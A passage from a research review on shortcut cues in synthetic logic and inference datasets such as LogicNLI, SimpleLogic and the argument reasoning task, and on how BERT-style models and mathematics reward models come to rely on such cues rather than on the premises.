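Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, describe a similar dataset with a wider range of logical forms. Their program draws names, adjectives and logical templates at random, and people then correct the sentences. The dataset has four equally frequent labels: entailment, contradiction, neutral and "paradox", which applies when the premises prove both the conclusion and its negation. The paper doesn't explain how the program chooses a conclusion for each label, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether negation or overlap could predict the label.

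To guard against shortcuts, Tian and colleagues used different names and adjectives in the training and test sets, so a model doesn't benefit from memorizing that "clever" often goes with entailment. This doesn't help with words like "not", which occur in both sets.

They also argue that the paradox label suppresses shortcuts, because a model has to consider the conclusion and its negation separately. To test this, they made a version of the dataset without paradoxes. RoBERTa's accuracy was 80.7% on this version and 68.3% on the full dataset. They then took longer problems that the model had answered correctly and asked it to judge each intermediate step of the proof. The model trained with paradoxes judged every step correctly in 53.1% of these problems, compared with 0.9% for the model trained without them.

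This second figure is suspiciously low. A six-step problem has about six intermediate statements, and a model that judged each one correctly 80.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in roughly 27% of problems. The model must have failed systematically on some kind of intermediate statement. It may have learned something about how the program chooses final conclusions that doesn't apply to the intermediate steps. The paradox label may not explain the difference between the versions, because the one without it also had fewer premises per item (15 instead of 24) and fewer training items (12,000 instead of 16,000).

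Tian and colleagues compare the models' accuracy only with that of random guessing and of people. The main experiments on RuleTaker and ProofWriter don't include a conclusion-only classifier either. Other researchers later found the negation cue in ProofWriter, and similar cues could exist in the other two datasets.

### Repeated premises and the choice of neutral items

Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, criticizes this whole family of datasets for building items around proofs. He reports that in some ProofWriter items with a supposed reasoning depth of five, the conclusion directly contains a premise, so a model could label them by matching text. He doesn't say how many such items there are. Clark and colleagues define the depth of a proved fact by its shortest proof. A stated premise would have depth zero under that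 definition, so these items may have been assigned the wrong depth.

Sileo's second objection applies more widely. A program that builds proofs gets entailed conclusions as a by-product, but it needs a special procedure for neutral ones, and sometimes for contradictions too. Sileo warns that this biases the sample, and JustLogic's uncertain items are a clear example.

His alternative is to generate the conclusion before determining its label, so the generation procedure can't depend on the label. A grammar produces between one and 32 premises and a single conclusion. The conclusion may use only names and predicates that occur in the premises, so it can't be about an unrelated topic. A prover then tests whether the premises are compatible with the conclusion and with its negation, and assigns the label.

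The label still affects which items the program keeps. Among random conclusions, neutral ones outnumber the others by a factor of about ten, and Sileo wanted equal numbers of each label. He trained a small classifier to predict the label from how often each logical operator occurs in the premises and the conclusion, then discarded the items it most confidently predicted to be neutral. The remaining neutral items should look more like the others, at least in their operator counts. The filter doesn't use word order, and it can't distinguish operators in the premises from those in the conclusion unless it counts them separately.

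Filtering can also reverse a cue. Suppose that short items with few operators are nearly always neutral. If the program deleted the neutral ones and kept the rest, the few short items left would nearly all be entailments or contradictions, so the same cue would now predict that an item isn't neutral. Deleting every item the classifier labels neutral, whatever its true label, would avoid this. Sileo doesn't specify which he did, and his experiments don't include a test without premises.

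One of his comparisons does isolate the method of generation. He regenerated LogicNLI using its original grammar and his own procedure, then trained the same language model on each version. Without further training, the model trained on the new version scored 57.4% on FOLIO, and the one trained on the original scored 50.5%. On three other datasets, the new version was better by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. FOLIO's validation set has about 200 items, so even the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

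## Correlations that logic itself produces

A dataset could still contain cues even if a program worded every conclusion with the same templates and attached only correct labels. Some statements are easier to prove than others, and some sets of premises prove more than others, and both differences are visible in the text.

### Why more premises prove more

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. In symbols, if Γ ⊨ C, then Γ ∪ {P} ⊨ C for any premise P. Adding a premise can, however, make an invalid argument valid. If a program draws premises at random, conclusions will therefore tend to follow more often from long lists of premises than from short ones.

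A small example shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose there are 20 adjectives that might describe Alice, the premises state that 8 of them do, and the conclusion applies one of the other 12 to her. Each rule has the form "if Alice is X, she is Y", with X and Y drawn at random. A rule leads directly from a fact to the conclusion with probability 1/20 × 8/19, or about 2.1%. The probability that at least one of n rules does so is

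1 − (1 − 0.021)ⁿ

This is 19% for 10 rules, 57% for 40 and 82% for 80. The true figures are higher, because a chain of several rules can also prove the conclusion.

With three labels, extra premises make entailments and contradictions more common and neutrals rarer. Under the closed-world assumption, monotonicity fails, since "Bob is not kind" counts as true until someone adds the premise "Bob is kind".

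### Why weaker conclusions are valid more often

A statement is logically weaker than another if it follows from the other but not the other way round. "A or B" is weaker than "A", so if a dataset draws the premises for both conclusions from the same source, "A or B" will follow from its premises at least as often as "A" does.

Two letters, A and B, have four combinations of truth values. Whether a conclusion follows from premises about them depends only on which combinations the premises leave open. Consistent premises leave at least one open, so there are 15 possible sets of open combinations. A conclusion follows if it is true in every open combination, so a conclusion that is true in m of the four combinations follows in 2ᵐ − 1 of the 15 cases.

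| Conclusion | True in | Entailed by | Contradicted by | Left open by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| A | 2 of 4 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| A or B | 3 of 4 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| A or not A | 4 of 4 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Conclusions with "or" are therefore more often entailed, and conclusions with "and" more often contradicted, even though no writer or template favored either. "Not A" has the same counts as "A", so this mechanism doesn't explain why plain negated sentences are so often false in other datasets. Real premises are not spread evenly over the 15 possibilities. This changes the size of the differences but not the order of the entailment column.

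In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in random logical formulas. They first tried a simple method that alternates between sampling valid and invalid premise-conclusion pairs. The table gives the share of conclusions with each main connective in 50,000 such pairs. The last row is the remainder.

| Main connective of the conclusion | Valid pairs (%) | Invalid pairs (%) |
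|---|---|---|
| or | 34 | 16 |
| and | 13 | 33 |
| not | 18 | 30 |
| if–then, or a single letter | 35 | 21 |

A program that read only the conclusion's main connective, answering "invalid" if it was "and" or "not" and "valid" otherwise, would be right 66% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. "Not" is probably a cue because it often negates a whole compound formula. "Or" and "if–then" statements are weak, so their negations are strong. The premises show the opposite pattern. "And" is the main connective in 35% of premises in valid pairs, compared with 20% in invalid pairs, because strong premises prove more.

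Evans and colleagues then removed these cues by choosing formulas in groups of four. Each group has two premises, A₁ and A₂, and two conclusions, B₁ and B₂. A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but neither premise entails the other's conclusion. For example, "p" entails "p or q", and "not p and not q" entails "not q", but swapping the conclusions makes both arguments invalid. The dataset includes all four pairings, so every conclusion appears once as valid and once as invalid, and a conclusion-only classifier gets exactly half of them right. This design excludes tautologies as conclusions, since a tautology would follow from both premises.

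A cue remains in the relation between premise and conclusion. Conclusions contain an average of 1.25 letters that are absent from the premise in valid pairs, and 1.60 in invalid ones. A small neural network given both formulas but not the order of their symbols scored 57.1% on the standard test set, so the remaining cues that don't depend on symbol order are weak.

### SimpleLogic and a BERT built by hand

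The best-known study of logical cues concerns premises rather than conclusions. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT can learn to reason when the language poses no difficulty. Each problem in their dataset, SimpleLogic, has facts such as "Alice is lonely", rules such as "If lonely, then tame", and a conclusion that applies a single adjective to Alice. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a vocabulary of 150, and each rule has one to three conditions. The label is true if the facts and rules prove the conclusion and false otherwise.

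In one problem, the conclusion is that Alice is dull. The proof goes from "lonely" to "tame" to "friendly" to "dull", using three of several dozen rules. Depth is the number of steps in the shortest proof, which here is three. For an unprovable conclusion, depth is how far an attempted proof must go before it fails.

The adjectives in SimpleLogic are interchangeable, so the conclusion alone doesn't help predict the label. The dataset would pass any conclusion-only test, even though its premises contain strong cues.

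Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can represent a correct solution by setting its parameters by hand. The first layer stores each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, filling any empty slot with a dummy condition that is always true. In each later layer, the attention mechanism copies the truth value of every proved adjective to the rules that have it as a condition. A small network then computes a truth value for each rule's conclusion:

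10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

Here s is the sum of the three conditions' values. The copying is slightly imprecise, so a proved condition has a value of at least 0.8 and an unproved one at most 0.2. If all three are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If one is missing, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Each such layer carries out one step of reasoning, and a BERT with n layers can solve every problem up to depth n − 2. The 12-layer version solved all problems up to depth 10.

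### Training BERT on two kinds of sample

The researchers then trained an ordinary BERT on examples. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would have been useless, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- **Rule-Priority (RP)** draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then the facts and rules themselves, and finally the conclusion. A program works out the label.
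- **Label-Priority (LP)** starts by arranging the adjectives in layers and labeling each one true or false at random. It adds rules that lead from one layer to the next in agreement with the labels, then random rules that don't conflict with them. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts.

Each dataset had 560,000 problems, 80,000 for each depth from 0 to 6. The table gives test accuracy at each depth, in percent, with the training data before the arrow and the test data after it. LP* is a variant of LP with more alternative proofs, and "RP, balanced" is a version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicts the label for problems with up to 80 rules.

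| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | RP and LP → RP and LP | RP and LP → LP* | RP, balanced → LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 | 97.6 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 | 93.1 |
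| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 | 68.1 |

At depth 6, the model trained on RP scored 95.5% on new RP problems but only 57.3% on LP problems. The rules of logic are the same in both, so a model that had learned them should have done equally well on both. Training on both kinds of problem didn't fix this, since accuracy dropped again on LP*.

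Zhang and colleagues say that both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but their pseudocode for LP can't quite do this. With five adjectives, for example, it makes at most two layers, so no proof needs more than one step. RP can produce every problem, so the model trained on RP failed on a kind of problem that its training data could have contained.

The paper's conclusion that BERT "has not learned to reason" is too sweeping for the model trained on RP, which still scored 96% on LP problems of depth 3, far more than it could have from rule counts alone. It seems to have learned a procedure that works for short proofs and to have relied on something less dependable for long ones. The model trained on LP did much worse, falling to 53% on RP problems of depth 2.

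### Rule count and branching factor

One such cue is the number of rules. In RP, roughly half of the problems with about 40 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Monotonicity explains the direction of this trend.

Another cue is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per premise when facts count as rules with one adjective:

(number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

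For example, 10 facts and 20 rules with three adjectives each give a branching factor of 70/30, or 2.3. With four adjectives per rule, it is 3.0. Conclusions follow less often when the branching factor is high, because a rule with more conditions is logically weaker. "If A, then D" entails "if A and B, then D", but not the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues call such features inherent to logical reasoning. They found that the share of true labels rises with the number of rules in RP, in LP and under uniform sampling, though the curve has a different shape in each. But monotonicity only compares a problem with the same problem plus a rule, so it doesn't guarantee that problems with many rules in a given dataset are true more often than different problems with few. A generator that stated fewer facts whenever it added rules could cancel or reverse the trend. The researchers allow for this by exempting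 adversarially built datasets.

To test whether BERT used the rule count, the researchers discarded examples so that each rule count had equal numbers of true and false labels. For instance, removing the surplus true examples from the 2,322 RP problems with 80 rules would leave only 339. On the balanced data, the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary RP fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6. This is good evidence that the model relied on the rule count or something closely related to it.

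Training on balanced data raised accuracy on LP problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. A model trained on LP itself scored 99.0%, so balancing closed about a quarter of the RP model's gap. The rest of the gap could come from other cues or from RP having too few long proofs of the kind that LP produces. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Their model trained on RP scored 50.0% on LP problems of depth 6, and balancing raised this to 57.2%. Both groups found an improvement at every depth from 3 to 6, but their scores for the same procedure differ by 7 and 11 points, about as much as the improvement itself. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Enström and colleagues also observed that the proportion of false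 conclusions increases with depth. If so, always answering "false" would score above 50% at depth 6, and some of these scores may be no better than that.

### Can such cues be removed?

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all such features together is computationally infeasible. Their method is to generate more problems than they need and discard the surplus, and its cost is easy to derive. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature are true, where p is above one half. To end up with equal numbers of true and false problems without changing how common the feature is, they have to generate

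k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as they keep. The closer p is to 1, the more problems they have to generate.

| Feature of the problem | Share true (%) | Problems to generate per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75 | 97.5 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor, 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 |

These are lower bounds, because each row balances only one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. Even for the rule count alone, the researchers balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, generating ten times as many as they kept. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as many. They describe the sampling required as growing roughly exponentially with the number of features, though three figures are too few to establish a growth rate.

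This drawback is specific to the method. A program could instead generate the facts and rules first, then choose a provable conclusion half the time and an unprovable one the other half. The label would then be true with probability one half whatever the premises, so no feature of the premises, such as the rule count or the branching factor, would carry information about the label by itself. The program would have to discard only the premises that prove every adjective or none. The data for one experiment in *To See the Unseen* (2026) seem to have been generated this way, since the program follows the RP recipe but selects a true adjective as the conclusion with probability 0.5. Selecting problems by depth afterward, as Zhang and colleagues did, could bring back some of the cues.

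This method doesn't remove cues that depend on premises and conclusion together. For instance, provable adjectives tend to appear in more rules than unprovable ones. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, weakened some of these cues by adding near-identical problems with opposite labels, but acknowledge that more complex ones remain. In one sense, Zhang and colleagues are right that no method can remove them all, because the premises and conclusion together determine the label. But to be useful, a dataset only has to be free of patterns that are much easier to learn than the logic, and their study doesn't show that this is infeasible.

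*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that generated data must be biased for a harder class of problems, the NP-hard ones, which have no known fast general algorithm. If a fast program generates an example together with its label, the program's random choices serve as a short proof of that label, because anyone can rerun the program with the same choices. Under the standard complexity-theory assumption that NP ≠ coNP, no NP-hard problem has such proofs for all its instances, so the program can only produce examples of an easier problem.

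Yehuda and colleagues also constructed an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first character of almost any long generated example reveals the label. But the fact that a problem is easier doesn't generally mean that it has a superficial cue. The theorem also doesn't cover SimpleLogic, because a fast algorithm can label any of its problems.

Their practical example resembles BERT's failure more closely. They trained a network to predict whether the results of one database query are always contained in those of another. It scored 94.2% on test data from the same generator as its training data, but much less on two test sets that a solver had labeled directly. A high score on data from the same generator is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a general method, even when the test items are new.

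### Later tests with other models

Enström and colleagues also tested whether writing out proofs helps. They trained BART, a text-generating model similar in size to BERT, to write a whole proof before answering. After training on RP, it scored 75.2% on LP across all depths, compared with 83.2% after training on balanced RP, so writing the proof had not stopped it from using the rule count.

A version that worked one step at a time did far better. BART proposed the next rule to apply, and a conventional program checked the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem. Accuracy was at least 99.8% for every combination of training and test data. The number of rules helps little in choosing the next one, which may be why the model no longer relied on it. But the program did part of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that BART could complete the whole proof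 alone.

No published study appears to have repeated the swap between RP and LP by fine-tuning a large general-purpose language model. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) trained 21 models on SimpleLogic, some of them considerably larger than the original BERT. Nineteen scored above 90%, and the other two performed at chance. But the test problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, and Zhang and colleagues' BERT had also done well under those conditions.

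Pirozelli and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, without training RoBERTa on logic. The classifier reached 61.2% on SimpleLogic, against a baseline of 50.0%, but stayed at the baseline on RuleTaker and LogicNLI. They attribute this to SimpleLogic's limited logic and uniform language. The classifier may also have relied on the length of the text, which increases with the number of rules.

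They then trained RoBERTa on SimpleLogic and tested its representations on the other datasets in the same way. The results were 51.0% on RuleTaker and 25.4% on LogicNLI, both within about a point of chance, so what RoBERTa learned from SimpleLogic did not help on either dataset. Training on one logic dataset can sometimes help on another, since RoBERTa reached 69.4% on RuleTaker after training on LogicNLI instead.

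## What a validity scorer learns from data with shortcuts

A scorer trained on data with a strong cue may depend on the cue heavily, slightly or not at all. Bayes' rule separates the scorer's evidence about an argument into evidence from the conclusion alone and evidence from how the premises bear on it.

### Splitting the score in two

For premises P and a conclusion C, the log-odds that the argument is valid are

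log [p(valid | P, C) / p(invalid | P, C)] = log [p(valid | C) / p(invalid | C)] + log [p(P | C, valid) / p(P | C, invalid)]

This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives p(valid | P, C) = p(valid | C) · p(P | C, valid) / p(P | C) and the corresponding expression for "invalid". Dividing the first by the second cancels p(P | C), and taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum.

The first term is the output of an ideal conclusion-only classifier. The second measures how much more often these premises accompany this conclusion in valid arguments than in invalid ones. A neural network's training loss is lowest when its output equals the sum of the two terms, even if it doesn't compute them separately. Training therefore pushes the network to include the first term whenever doing so lowers the loss.

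A perfect reasoner would not need the first term. If the premises entail the conclusion and the labels are correct, these premises never occur with this conclusion in an invalid item. The second term is then infinite because its denominator is zero, and adding a finite number to it changes nothing. If the premises don't entail the conclusion, the second term is minus infinity.

An imperfect reasoner gets only a finite number from the premises. It may fail to follow a long proof and be able to tell only that the premises look somewhat more typical of a valid argument. The first term can then decide the answer.

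Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions, and a program wraps 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones in a stock phrase like "The claim that … holds true". The odds of validity are then 3 to 1 for a wrapped conclusion and 1 to 7 for a bare one. A classifier that labels every wrapped conclusion valid and every bare one invalid is right on 90% of the valid items and 70% of the invalid ones, or 80% overall.

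Now suppose an argument has a bare conclusion, and a scorer rates its premises as three times as typical of valid arguments as of invalid ones. Combined with the evidence from the bare conclusion, this gives odds of 3 to 7 that the argument is valid, or a 30% chance, so the scorer rejects it. This is the best available judgment for data from the same program, but it becomes a mistake once the wrapper no longer correlates with validity.

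For a rough estimate of the accuracy lost, suppose a scorer solves 60% of items by reasoning and follows the wrapper on the rest. If the wrapper gives the right answer for a share *a* of those remaining items, the scorer's accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4*a*.

| Wrapper in the test data | Accuracy of the wrapper rule | Accuracy of the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| On 90% of valid and 30% of invalid conclusions, as in training | 80% | 92% |
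| Equally common on both | 50% | 80% |
| On 30% of valid and 90% of invalid conclusions | 20% | 68% |

The calculation assumes that the wrapper is as reliable on items the scorer can't solve as on those it can. Real data may well violate this, for instance if the hardest proofs also have the most regular wording. The first row could then be anywhere from 80% (if every misleading wrapper fell on an unsolved item) to 100% (if none did), and the last row anywhere from 60% to 80%.

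An ordinary test set can't reveal the problem, because a different scorer that solved 84% of items and guessed on the rest would also score 92%. That scorer would keep the same score in all three rows.

The split also has a limitation, because its second term isn't purely logical. BERT relied on the number of rules in SimpleLogic problems, which hurt its performance on problems sampled differently. The number of rules is a property of the premises, so this shortcut belongs to the second term. A scorer could therefore give the first term no weight and still be relying on shortcuts rather than reasoning.

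### An argument test with its cue mirrored

The clearest case of a model that relied almost entirely on the cue comes from informal arguments. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) presents items with a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that all other search engines do redirect to Google, which would support the opposite claim.

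Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on this task 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people, despite having only 1,210 training items. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, which is equivalent to a conclusion-only test because the warrants are what the model has to judge.

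Niven and Kao next built a mirrored test set by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. Every pair of warrants occurs once with each answer, so the warrants alone give no information about the answer. The table shows BERT's test accuracy in percent.

| BERT's input | Original, median | Original, best run | Mirrored, median | Mirrored, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
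| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

In the worked example's terms, BERT's median of 50.5% on the mirrored set means that it solved about 1% of the items and followed cues on nearly all the rest.

The original test set alone would not have established this. Niven and Kao report that the best warrant-only run reached 71%, and that adding the reason contributed four points and the claim two. They argue that cues therefore explain the whole 77%. But these figures are the best of 20 runs, and adding the reason or the claim lowered the median, probably because more runs failed to train.

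The strongest cue found was the word "not". When only one warrant contains it, that warrant is right 61% of the time across the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test set. This is too weak to explain BERT's test score, so BERT must have found subtler patterns. It also relied on "not" less than two simpler models did.

Niven and Kao overstate their result a little when they conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". A model that chose the same warrant for a claim and for its negation would score exactly 50% on the mirrored set, even if it could judge fairly well which warrants suit the reason. The result does show that BERT made almost no use of whether the claim was affirmed or denied, which is essential to doing the task properly. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain this, since the negated versions of most claims already occurred elsewhere in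 the dataset.

### The same conclusions with edited premises

Models trained on SNLI behave quite differently. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the conclusion alone. They then took test items whose label a simple model could predict, either from the conclusion alone or from word counts over both sentences, and rewrote the premise to change the label while keeping the conclusion the same.

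In one item, the conclusion is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. The edited premise has her sitting on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment. One researcher wrote 50 such edits for each of the six possible label changes, and the other checked them without seeing either label. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited items, in percent.

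| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it was clearly using the premises. A model that used only the conclusion would mostly have repeated the old label and scored close to zero, and a word-count model given both sentences scored only 16%.

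RoBERTa was probably using the cue as well. If it solved 73% of items and followed the conclusion on the others, its accuracy on ordinary test items should be 0.73 + 0.27 · 0.70, or 92%. The actual figure was 91%, though the model behind this estimate is crude and the close match may be partly coincidence. Some of the edited labels are also debatable. The researchers' Cohen's kappa of 0.78 implies that they agreed on the label for roughly 85% of the edited items, so RoBERTa may have solved more than 73% of them.

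Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. With 50 items, sampling error can't explain a difference that large. One possible reason is that a conclusion written to be neutral keeps its invented purpose or detail after the edit, and RoBERTa still associates these with the neutral label. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report which wrong labels the model predicted.

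They repeated the experiment on a related task, in which the model has to say whether an extra sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. They again changed only the context, and RoBERTa answered about 75% of the 300 edited items correctly. They therefore treat a high conclusion-only score only as a warning sign.

The difference from the warrant task may be due to the amount of training data. SNLI has several hundred times as many training items, enough for a model to learn how captions bear on conclusions. The warrant task has 1,210, from which BERT may have been able to learn only a few cues. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by training models on SNLI subsets of different sizes and evaluating them on edited premises. The result would matter for logic datasets, many of which are closer in size to the warrant task.

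### Conclusions with unrelated premises

Rewriting premises by hand is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* instead swaps premises at random between items, as in the JustLogic control described earlier. It does this for items that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction, and counts how often the model changes its answer.

The researchers tested 12 fine-tuned models. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with two labels, the models changed 97% to 100% of these answers when the premise was swapped for one about something else. On MultiNLI they changed only 47% to 82%, so every model kept at least 18% of the answers, and the worst kept more than half. The researchers also checked 50 of the swapped MultiNLI pairs by hand, and the original answer was no longer right in any of them.

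The log-odds split suggests how this result and the one with edited premises can both be true, though they seem to conflict. An edited premise is about the conclusion and gives strong evidence for the new label. An unrelated premise is unlike anything in training, because MultiNLI's workers wrote even their neutral sentences with the premise in view. A model that can't use such a premise has only the first term left. This explanation is an inference, and differences between the datasets may also contribute, since the researchers had to leave out SNLI. Its captions are so alike that only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were neutral.

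The size of the cue in a dataset was a poor guide to how much models depended on it. In three reading-comprehension datasets, classifiers that saw the question but not the passage beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points. Yet models trained on both changed over 95% of their answers when the passage was swapped. Where the cue gave a gain of under 10 points, nearly all models depended on it very little.

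Prompted models can show the same weakness. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed 93% of its MultiNLI answers after the swap. With nine examples it changed 62%, even though its ordinary accuracy had improved. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had memorized some of the test items. It's also possible that the examples just made it less likely to answer "neutral".

As on JustLogic, a model that only measured word overlap could do very well on the swap test.

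### Reward models that never see the problem

Most scorers of reasoning are reward models for mathematics, which are language models trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. One common use is best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and the reward model picks one.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four such models: two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome and a process reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They used problems from five datasets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. In one condition, they gave the reward model only the solution. In another, they paired the solution with a different problem.

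The table shows the accuracy of the selected solutions, in percent, averaged over four of the datasets. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama models chose among eight from a much weaker generator.

| What the reward model reads | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, single solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
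| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Problem and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

With the problem deleted, the Skywork models lost 0.4 and 0.2 of the two or three points they had gained from selection. The Llama models, which had gained more, lost 3.0 and 1.9 points. The Skywork models therefore kept 81% and 93% of their gains, and the Llama models kept 71% and 77%. "Barely changes" is a fair description of the Skywork results but somewhat generous for the Llama results.

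Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and make little use of the problem statement. There are two reasons to think this is mostly a different fault from that of a validity scorer that doesn't need the premises, although the two look similar.

A mathematical solution usually repeats its premises. "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 7 left" includes everything needed to check the subtraction. A reader without the problem can't tell whether Tom started with 12 apples, but models seldom make that kind of mistake on easy problems, and most errors are visible in the solution itself. A scorer that sees only the solution can therefore still be checking the reasoning. If it sees only the conclusion "Tom has 7 apples left", it has no premises or steps to check.

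The swapped problems also show that the reward models use the problem when they are given one. A scorer that used only the solution would give it the same score whatever the problem. But with a wrong problem, the two Llama models did worse than no reward model at all, and the larger Skywork model lost nearly all its gain. Changing only the numbers in a problem also changed the Skywork 1.5B model's scores, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues report only the size of these changes, not whether the scores went down, as they should have.

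The experiments don't show why the models rank solutions so well without seeing the problem. The models may be checking the algebra, or they may have learned that correct solutions tend to be short, confident or neatly laid out. The second would be a shortcut in the full sense. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could insert one wrong step into a correct solution without changing its style.

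Other studies give some reason to suspect that style affects scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are correct and some labels are wrong, which teaches models to reward fluency. The surplus of correct steps is a simple case of the first term, because a scorer that starts with high odds that a step is correct needs strong evidence to call it wrong.

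In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 chains of reasoning without changing the final answers and scored them with five such models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most vulnerable, with an inflation rate of 47.6% for a change they call step inflation.

### Step scorers trained with a prover's labels

A prover can supply correct labels for steps as well as for whole arguments. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used such labels to train step scorers, in a method called FoVer. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write formal solutions. For 20,000 steps in symbolic logic, the prover Z3 labeled a step correct if the premises it cited were inconsistent with the negation of its result. For another 20,000 steps, in formal proofs about word problems, the proof assistant Isabelle checked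 each step while assuming the others were correct.

These data should be free of the patterns that come from writing a step to fit a label, because a language model wrote every step before anyone knew whether it was right. But language models may make mistakes in recognizable places. In one example, the problem states ¬BA, where BA is a single symbol, and the solution cites this as "fact6" and derives ¬B. A scorer has to look up fact6 to see that the step is wrong. But if steps that derive a bare letter from a single fact were usually wrong, a scorer could learn to reject them without looking anything up. Kamoi and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect steps overall, which doesn't remove this kind of cue.

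They report no control in which a scorer is trained without the premises, so the main evidence is transfer to other tasks. The table compares the language models before and after training. For ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human labels, it gives the probability, in percent, that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one. The other figures are the accuracy of the best of seven solutions.

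| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| FOLIO | 58.6 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| LogicNLI | 39.2 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 49.6 |
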